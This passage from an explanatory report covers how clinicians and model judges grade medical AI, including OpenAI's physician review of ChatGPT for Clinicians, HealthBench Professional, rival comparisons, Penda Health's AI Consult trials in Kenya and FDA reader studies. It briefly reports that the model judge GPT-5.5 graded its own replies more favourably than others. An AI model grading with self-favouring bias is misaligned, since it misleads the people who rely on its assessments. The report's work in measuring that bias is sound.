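In the missing-information study, the best judge disagreed with each clinician on about a quarter of the replies. With $d$ = 0.25, measuring the bias to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 outputs per model. At $75 per output, that costs $7,200, about a third of the $22,500 for grading all 300. Checking 30 outputs would cost $2,250, but the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to detect an 11-point bias like the one GPT-5.5 showed towards its own replies.

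To measure the bias to within 5 points, clinicians would have to grade about 384 outputs per model. The hospital has only 300, so it would do better to have clinicians grade them all and skip the judge. Model judges save the most money when a team compares many versions of one system on the same kind of case, because one large check of the judge can serve for several versions. The team would still need to repeat the check from time to time, since a new version may make errors that did not appear in the outputs the judge graded before.

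## A company's physician review before release: ChatGPT for Clinicians

A large AI company can pay for far more grading than a hospital, which has to budget its clinicians' hours to get 300 outputs graded. When OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians on 22 April 2026, it reported that physicians had tested the product in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. OpenAI chose the testers, ran the test and published the result. The sample is large enough to make the percentage fairly precise, but it's less clear what the percentage measures.

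### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, describes a free version of ChatGPT for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. This version searches the medical literature, cites its sources, and drafts documents such as referral letters. Users remain responsible for all care decisions, and OpenAI advises them to verify information independently.

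OpenAI's physician advisers tested the conversations "in their daily work across clinical care, documentation, and research", according to the announcement quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. OpenAI also reported a citation check on 355 examples. Three independent physicians named the right sources for each example, and the product cited those sources more often than human physicians did. This result doesn't show whether the product's answers represented the sources correctly.

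The same announcement includes a larger figure, 700,000. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* describes it as the number of responses that advisers have reviewed to date, covering possible uses of ChatGPT by both clinicians and patients, so it is not a test of this product. The advisers assessed quality, reasoning, trustworthiness and safety (Optometry Times, 2026). A brief item on gentic.news, based on a story in The Decoder, puts the number of reviewers at more than 260 doctors from 60 countries, which would mean an average of up to about 2,700 responses each.

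OpenAI says it worked with hundreds of physician advisers to improve the product, so some graders may have tested something they helped shape. The articles quoting the announcement don't state how many advisers took part in the test, how many graded each response, how they defined "safe and accurate", how often they agreed, or how serious the failures were.

### How precise the 99.6% is

If the figure refers to 6,924 independent responses, about 28 of them failed. (Because of rounding, the true count could be anywhere from 25 to 31.) The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a failure rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ responses is

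$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p}$ = 0.004 and $n$ = 6,924, the interval runs from about 0.25% to 0.55%, or 2,500 to 5,500 failures per million responses. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence, a rival AI tool for physicians, receives more than a million questions a day. A product with that much traffic and a 0.4% failure rate would give about 4,000 faulty answers a day. Many might be harmless, since a response could presumably fail for a minor inaccuracy.

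The calculation treats the responses as independent, but one adviser's conversations probably resemble each other, and some advisers may grade more strictly than others. In a hypothetical case with 200 advisers, about 35 conversations each, and a correlation of 0.05 between two grades from the same adviser, the interval would widen to roughly 0.16% to 0.65%.

It is also unclear what OpenAI counted, because the advisers tested conversations but rated responses, and a conversation can contain several. If conversations averaged three responses, a 0.4% failure rate would mean about 83 failed responses. If each was in a different conversation, 1.2% of conversations would have contained a failure, and a doctor using the tool may care more about that rate.

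Grading errors could matter more than any of this. If the physicians notice a share $s$ of the real failures and wrongly fail a share $f$ of the good responses, then a true failure rate of $q$ produces a measured rate of

$$s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

If physicians catch half of the failures and never mark a good response as a failure, a measured failure rate of 0.4% means a true rate of 0.8%. But if they wrongly fail one good response in 250, they would report 0.4% even for a product that never failed. The confidence interval doesn't account for either kind of error.

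Both are plausible. Most of the sentences flagged in the MAIRA-X study were flagged by only one of the three radiologists. OpenAI's advisers may also have had trouble recognising wrong answers. Testing a tool in daily work makes the questions realistic, but doctors often look something up because they don't know the answer. An adviser who didn't then check the sources could easily have missed a slightly wrong dose in a fluent answer.

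### The rule of three

A company would like to report no failures at all, at least of the most serious kind. Even then, the true rate may not be zero. If a product fails at a rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

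This is the rule of three, which also gives the 3% limit for the 100 AMIE chats in Boston, none of which a supervisor had to stop. If 300 cases show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The table also shows the cost of having one clinician spend ten minutes on each case at $150 an hour.

| Cases with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Grading cost |
|---|---|---|
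| 100 | 3% | $2,500 |
| 300 | 1% | $7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $75,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $750,000 |

The rule also applies to groups of patients within a large test. If 300 of the 6,924 responses concerned pregnant women and none of those failed, the failure rate for pregnant women could still be as high as 1%, two and a half times the overall rate. A hospital that mostly treats one kind of patient would learn much less from the 99.6% figure than the sample size suggests.

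### Whether the test resembles real use

A failure rate measured in a test applies to a clinic only if the clinic's questions are about as hard as the test's. Suppose a product fails on 0.2% of routine questions and 5% of difficult ones. If 4% of the test questions are difficult, the overall failure rate is about 0.4%. If 15% of a hospital's questions are difficult, its failure rate there will be about 0.9%.

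OpenAI's advisers used the product in their own work, which is a better test than exam questions. But they knew they were testing it, and may have asked different questions from those a hurried colleague would ask. They were also all physicians, while the users include pharmacists and nurse practitioners. OpenAI gives users its current models, so the April figure may describe a model they no longer use.

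A high average score can hide failures in rare but dangerous situations. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's separate product for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. That result could be consistent with a figure like 99.6% even if both came from the same product. If emergencies made up 0.5% of conversations, a chatbot that mishandled half of them and got everything else right would still score over 99.7%.

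### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a much harder test, HealthBench Professional, alongside the product. It covers three kinds of task: questions about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the rubrics, as they did for the original HealthBench. This time they also wrote the conversations, while chatting with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and at least three physicians adjudicated each conversation's rubric.

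About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. If such conversations made up 10% of the original pool, they would make up about 28% of the test. For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer tasks in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit.

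| April 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The product scored 59.0 here and passed 99.6% of the advisers' ratings. Both results can be right because a reply to a difficult question can be safe and accurate but omit half of what the rubric rewards. A score of 59.0 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the replies were dangerous, and replies can pass the advisers' review without being nearly perfect.

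Most of the product's 15-point lead over the physicians came from the Clinicians workspace, which added 10.9 points to GPT-5.4's score. Without the workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 4.4 points higher than the physicians and 1.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The workspace may have helped by finding better sources, but The Decoder notes that some of the gain could come from how OpenAI built the benchmark. The physicians may also have lost points for brevity, as they probably did on the original HealthBench.

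Newer models reach about the same level without the workspace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, gives these scores, adjusted for the length of the replies:

| September 2026 | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

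The April scores may not have had the same adjustment, so comparisons between the two tables are rough.

### The developer as examiner

OpenAI built both the test and the product that scored highest on it. It could have unintentionally favoured its own models, for example by rewarding the style of answer it trains them to give. The test's design may also have put them at a disadvantage. If physicians kept conversations because an OpenAI model had handled them badly, the test would cover more of that model's weaknesses than of its rivals'.

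OpenAI replies that anyone can read the benchmark's criteria and run the test, and that its models also rank highly on outside leaderboards such as Stanford's MedHELM. Its own results are also somewhat reassuring, because Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5 by only 2.5 points, and a judge's bias toward its own company's models could be larger than that. When Feng and colleagues had models compare answers to clinical questions, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

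Other companies can publish their own scores. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence says its model beat Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI apparently doesn't always win on its own test, but each company came first in the results it chose to publish. A drawback of open data is that developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or not.

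The open data covers the benchmark but not the advisers' 6,924 conversations, so outsiders can't check the 99.6% figure by regrading those responses.

### An independent comparison, and its critics

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. None of the companies that make these products ran the study.

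TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models outperformed the clinical tools in all three stages. The first stage used 500 licensing exam questions, and the margin was sometimes trivial. Claude scored 90.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, a difference of three questions. The gap was much larger on 500 HealthBench items graded by a panel of three AI models. The general models scored between 77 and 88 out of 100, and the clinical tools scored 61 and 63.

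Peer reviewers objected that the general models could have learned the answers to these public questions during training. In response, Oermann's team added a third stage with 100 real questions that physicians had asked a chatbot. Twelve US clinicians graded the answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, with three grading each answer and none knowing which tool had produced it. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which did about as well as Google's AI Overviews.

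In this stage, the graders didn't know the source of the answers, and three of them judged each one. OpenAI doesn't mention either protection in its account of its own test. Spichak (2026) interviewed two outside experts for *Generalist Versus Specialist*, and both found this stage the most persuasive part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also thought that the general models' fluent, conversational style gave them an advantage, which blinding can't remove. By the rule of three, 100 questions are far too few to measure rare failures.

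UpToDate objected to the study's small sample and lack of a rigorous reference standard. It also pointed out that nobody could reproduce the result, because the researchers had published only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its software to power their own competing medical AI and it had refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as required.

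### The opposite result

Soon afterwards, Feng and colleagues released a study in which OpenEvidence came first. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Then 149 physicians in 36 states compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing the source. In the main analysis, graders saw the answers without citations, because citations might have revealed the source.

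The researchers scored each system by subtracting its percentage of losses from its percentage of wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. It still led among graders without an OpenEvidence account, but by a smaller margin.

None of the authors works for OpenEvidence. They set the statistical analysis in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation, so the graders may not be typical.

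The graders also agreed less than the reported agreement of 74% to 77% suggests. Feng and colleagues counted two graders as agreeing if their marks were within one point on a five-point scale. Two people choosing marks at random would agree by this measure 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs). Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. Feng and colleagues describe most of these values as "moderate to high", which overstates the agreement.

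One possible reason for the conflicting results is that the two studies took their questions from different tools. General models did better on the questions Oermann's team took from a version of ChatGPT licensed to an organisation, while OpenEvidence did better on those Feng and colleagues took from OpenEvidence itself. Doctors may ask the two tools different kinds of questions, and each may be better at the kind it usually gets.

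That can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench questions and got opposite results. In the *Nature Medicine* study, AI judges graded the answers, and OpenEvidence trailed the general models by at least 14 points. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy. The question samples and model versions differed, but the grading method probably accounts for some of the reversal. Under a rubric, an answer earns points for covering the listed items, while a specialist comparing two answers can give credit for whatever seems most useful.

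### What independence adds

Independent researchers have less reason to choose cases that suit one product, and a company can't stop them from publishing a bad result. This makes the *Nature Medicine* study more credible as a comparison than a ranking in a product announcement. But an independent study can still have a small sample, atypical questions or graders who disagree, and its researchers can have interests of their own. OpenAI's advisers tested about 70 times as many conversations as the *Nature Medicine* study had real questions. A company's own review could therefore be the better design for estimating how often a product fails, if outsiders could check it.

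Neither study tested ChatGPT for Clinicians, so neither can be used to check the 99.6% figure. An outside team could check it by drawing 1,000 responses at random from real use, with users' consent and patients' details removed, and having two clinicians in the right specialty grade each one. At $25 per grading, this would cost about $50,000. The team would expect about 4 failures if the true failure rate is 0.4% and about 20 if it is 2%, so even a sample this small could reveal a serious underestimate of the failure rate.

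## Clinicians grading care in live use: Penda Health in Kenya

An AI tool's answer helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, outside physicians graded the care itself, comparing visits where an AI tool had checked the clinician's decisions with visits where it had not. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, but patients did not report significantly better recoveries. A later randomised trial in the same chain also found that experts graded care with the tool higher, but patients' outcomes were not significantly better.

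### A second check during the visit

Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, deliver much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda they type notes on each visit into an electronic record. Whenever they finish an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends what they have typed to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

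In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The clinician removed the drug after a red alert warned that nothing in the record suggested an infection it would treat.

### Assigning the tool, then promoting it

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout that ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. Some left before the start, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Splitting the staff within each clinic made the groups more comparable, because clinics in different areas treat different patients. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

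The tool made little difference at first. Penda ran it silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, to count the alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians with the tool were often missing or ignoring its advice. Penda's staff watched them work and found that the tool responded too slowly. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds, and the team rewrote the tool's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics couldn't do.

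Penda actively promoted the tool from 1 March. Colleagues coached the clinicians who had it, and Penda sent each of these clinicians their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues call the later effect significantly greater, but a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for treatment errors, so some of the growth could be due to chance.

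The main results cover only the period from 1 March onward. They measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, because the clinicians without the tool received no equivalent coaching.

### How the physicians graded visits

Physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits, about one in seven. The main results cover visits after 1 March, around 60% of all visits, so they probably rest on about 3,300 graded visits. OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, selected the 108 graders, 29 of them from Kenya.

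The graders saw the patient's age, sex and vital signs, the clinician's notes, any test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. They knew that the visits came from primary care in Kenya and what resources the clinics had. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. Clinicians wrote every note, so the blinding was stronger than in the AMIE studies, where a grader could recognise a chatbot's prose.

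The clinician reviewers scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5: the history and examination, the choice of tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The reviewers also ticked specific failures on a list, such as a missing referral.

The physicians' training included video calls, regular question sessions and example answers for every score, yet agreement was low. On the 1,387 visits that two physicians graded, kappa for whether there was an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests, and was 0.23 for diagnosis. Given how common diagnostic errors were, this means that when one physician marked a diagnostic error, the second agreed only about half the time.

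Inconsistent grading can't by itself explain the tool's good result, because random grading errors make a real improvement look smaller. If graders notice 60% of real errors and wrongly mark an error in 20% of good visits, both with and without the tool, a true improvement of 10 percentage points would appear as 4 (10 × (0.6 − 0.2)). A false improvement would require a systematic difference between the groups, such as fuller notes in one of them.

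### Fewer errors in every category

The error rates below are approximate, because they come from working backwards from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 8.8 (6 to 11) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 3.6 (0 to 7) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
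| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 5.5 (2 to 8) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 7.2 (4 to 10) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

One fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits is a large effect for a tool that runs in the background. But graders still found a treatment error in half of all visits with the tool. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reductions were similar, except that the reduction in history-taking errors fell to 25% and the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

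### Whether patients recovered better

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool were not feeling better (95% interval 3.3% to 4.4%), compared with 4.3% without it (3.7% to 4.9%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no follow-up answer. The two groups had almost identical rates of unplanned return visits and of going to another clinic or a pharmacist.

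PATH, a global health organisation based in Seattle, was already preparing a trial that would measure outcomes more carefully. Before the results, Bilal Mateen of the trial team told GeekWire (*PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*) that the trial would test whether the tool reduced treatment failures, emergency admissions and deaths. He said, "I don't know the answer yet".

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a trial of AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

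Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Two Kenyan family physicians independently decided whether each reported event counted, and a third decided if they still disagreed after discussion. So this outcome also relied on clinicians' judgment, but they were judging what had happened to the patient.

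Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. Adjustment is appropriate here, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it went to hospital or died, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

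The trial did support the earlier graders' findings on the quality of the written record. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, headlined its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That claim relies mainly on these ratings, because the decisions the team counted directly differed little with the tool. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

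### Good advice that clinicians did not take

The trial's panel also graded AI Consult's output, as most of the studies in earlier sections did with other systems. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Those ratings are not enough to judge whether the tool is ready for use, because clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice about whether to follow it was justified in just 28% of the cases.

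Grading a tool's output measures the quality of its advice, but care improves only if the clinician has made a mistake that is visible in the record, the tool flags it, the clinician acts, and the change helps. In an invented example, clinicians make a diagnostic error in 35 of 100 visits. The tool correctly flags 20 of these and clinicians fix 8, while misleading alerts cause 2 new errors. The tool has caught more than half of the errors, but the number of visits with an error has fallen only from 35 to 29. That drop is close to the one at Penda.

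Grading the care also reveals effects that can't be found by reading the alerts. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a serious burden for a busy clinic, although the trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. But these grades apply to one tool used by one staff, and a clinic that gave its clinicians AI Consult without Penda's coaching might see much less benefit.

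### Why better grades did not bring measurably better recoveries

Both studies were too small to detect the benefit that the grades would suggest. PATH's trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, each group needs about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2} \times D$$

patients, where $D$ allows for patients of the same clinician having similar outcomes. The trial's planners used 1.5. If failures fell by 15%, about as much as diagnostic errors did, the rate would go from 2.0% to 1.7%, and each group would need about 47,000 patients, ten times as many as the trial had. The trial therefore makes a halving unlikely but can't rule out a fall of 15%. In Penda's phone calls, the share of patients not feeling better was 12% lower with the tool, which is what a real but modest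 benefit might look like.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so its control group probably included clinicians who had just used AI Consult for 11 weeks and may have kept the habits they learned.

Coarse measurement may also explain the trial's result, because some outcomes are poor measures of good care. Missing answers can't explain it, since the trial lost touch with only about 1% of patients. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be satisfied with an unnecessary antibiotic, so a tool that prevents such prescriptions could lead more of them to seek care elsewhere.

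Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to show. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent the child home, the trial might well have recorded a normal recovery.

Many of the graded errors probably mattered little to recovery. The table gives the share of visits in which graders marked each failure.

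| Failure | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Inappropriate medicine | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Needed medicine missing | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| Wrong dose | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Patient not sent for more urgent or advanced care when needed | 11.1% | 10.7% |

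The tool significantly reduced the first four failures but not the last three, which are among the most likely to leave a patient ill. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold contributes to drug resistance, but the patient will usually recover.

### Did the graders reward fuller notes?

The graders could judge only what the clinician had written down. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't record the answer could lose marks for history. Treatment scores also depended on the notes. An antibiotic with "no indication based on documented findings" got the lowest score, so the same prescription could be graded as an error after a short note and as acceptable after a longer one. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

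The benefit was larger when models graded the records. GPT-4.1's grades of the same kind of records showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% from the physicians' grades. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a similar model had been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them. Penda had also coached clinicians to clear its red alerts, which they could do by writing more in their notes.

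*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared graders who had only the records with graders who had met the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker interviewed each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians also graded the two plans from the written records.

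| Graders | Plans with an error before the feedback | Change after it, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Physicians who examined the patient, 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 (not significant) |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 (p < 0.01) |

Graders who relied on records saw a clear improvement, while those who had met the patients saw almost none. Laboratory results were closer to the judgment of those who had met the patients. After the feedback, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and only one was positive. Yet they reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, so clinicians' own reports are weak evidence that a tool improves care. The same caution applies to Penda, where everyone with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their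 care.

The gap in Kano came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the academic physicians gave more credit for treating. Fuller notes don't fully explain the gap. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have doubted that those patients would benefit. The 59 patients were also not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the on-site physician saw serious harm or a large change between the two plans.

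Better notes can't fully explain the results at Penda either. In several cases, including the metronidazole one, the records before and after an alert confirm that the clinician changed the treatment. In PATH's trial, spending on antibiotics was also about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25), a figure that doesn't depend on any grader's opinion. But that is only about 4% of what the clinics charged for antibiotics, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Neither study establishes how much of the 13% reduction in treatment errors came from better treatment and how much from better notes.

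## Clinician review as a condition of use: US device rules and Utah's prescription pilot

The researchers at Penda compared the decisions clinicians made while treating patients, with and without an AI tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell AI medical devices, often relies on the same comparison made with stored cases. In Utah, physicians must instead approve every prescription renewal that an AI system recommends. If they agree with it often enough, the state can let it renew prescriptions without their prior approval.

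### Testing the clinician and the device together

The FDA doesn't grade an AI device's outputs itself. The company runs the tests and submits the results. Clinicians usually set the reference standard, and if the device helps people interpret images, the company often tests clinicians too. The usual design is a multi-reader multi-case study:

1. The company collects cases with and without the disease, and experts who won't be readers establish the right answer for each.
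2. It recruits readers who resemble the device's future users, such as emergency doctors for a device that looks for fractures.
3. Every reader interprets every case twice, once with the device and once without, typically weeks apart so that the first reading fades from memory.
4. At each reading, the reader scores how likely the disease is.
5. Analysts calculate each reader's accuracy with and without the device, then average the differences.

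The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a random case with the disease a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

The analysis has to allow for luck in the choice of both readers and cases. A device might look good because these readers were unusually weak, or because these cases happened to suit it. With $J$ readers and $K$ cases, the uncertainty in the measured benefit is roughly

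$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{RC}^2}{JK}$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ is how much the benefit varies between readers, $\sigma_C^2$ is how much it varies between cases, and $\sigma_{RC}^2$ is the remaining variation. Adding cases does not shrink the first term. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 0.05 between readers, a study's margin of error is at least 0.044 with five readers and at least 0.02 with 24, however many cases it includes.

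OsteoDetect is software that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays. According to the FDA's 2018 decision summary, 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without it. The company also tested the software alone on a separate set of 1,000 images.

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with OsteoDetect | OsteoDetect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.840 | 0.889 | 0.965 |
| Fractures detected | 74.7% | 80.3% | 92.1% |
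| X-rays without a fracture read correctly | 88.9% | 91.4% | 90.2% |

The AUC rose by 0.049, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.080. The device helped, but clinicians who used it still missed about one fracture in five, while the software alone missed about one in twelve. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that clinicians overruled or overlooked some of the device's correct marks. Testing the software alone is cheaper and shows what it can find, but only the reader study measures how clinicians use its output.

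A reader study works best when the answer is a score or a yes-or-no judgment. A model that drafts a whole X-ray report can be right about a fracture and wrong about the lungs, so someone also has to grade the text.

### What FDA scientists say about grading generative AI

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) compares benchmarks, human evaluation and model judges as ways to grade model outputs. All three authors were at the FDA's device center when they wrote it, though Sidulova has since moved to Medtronic, a device maker. The work is a research paper, so companies don't have to follow it.

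Garcia and colleagues consider human evaluation the most clinically relevant of the three. Experts can notice subtle cues, potential harms and biases that an automated score misses, and they can assess a new medical task without a new test. But their reviews are expensive, slow and inconsistent. Garcia and colleagues recommend blinding, randomization and structured forms to limit bias, and note that a study's result can depend on which experts take part and how many.

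To show how benchmarks can mislead, the paper cites a popular programming test. Small changes to the test lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%, possibly because the original questions were in the models' training data. Model judges could monitor a device for declining performance after it goes on sale, but any error in the judge carries over into the assessment of the device. Garcia and colleagues therefore want developers to show that a judge reproduces human assessments before relying on it, and to keep rechecking it.

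They expect the best evaluations to combine benchmarks for broad coverage, experts for targeted review, and model judges working under human supervision. For safety-critical uses, they think current evidence supports using model judges alongside clinicians, but not in place of them. That fits the results from Rwanda and the missing-information study. But the paper sets no panel sizes or pass marks, so a company following it would still have to decide how many clinicians are enough.

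### Software that avoids device review

Much clinical software never goes through device review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, administrative software, general wellness software and most electronic record systems are not medical devices. The Act also exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or an ECG.
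- It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

MAIRA-X would fail the first condition because it analyzes X-rays. A text tool that suggests treatments to doctors and cites its sources could meet all four. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to be more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

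The fourth condition makes the clinician a safeguard. The law requires only that the clinician be able to check the recommendation, so a company can meet the condition even if busy clinicians rarely check.

### Three jobs for a reviewing clinician

"A clinician reviews the output" can describe three different jobs.

| Job | What the clinician decides | Who benefits if the clinician spots an error |
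|---|---|---|
| Grading before use | Whether the system is good enough to use | Future patients |
| Approving in use | Whether this output should reach this patient | This patient |
| Auditing afterwards | Whether the system is still good enough | Mainly later patients |

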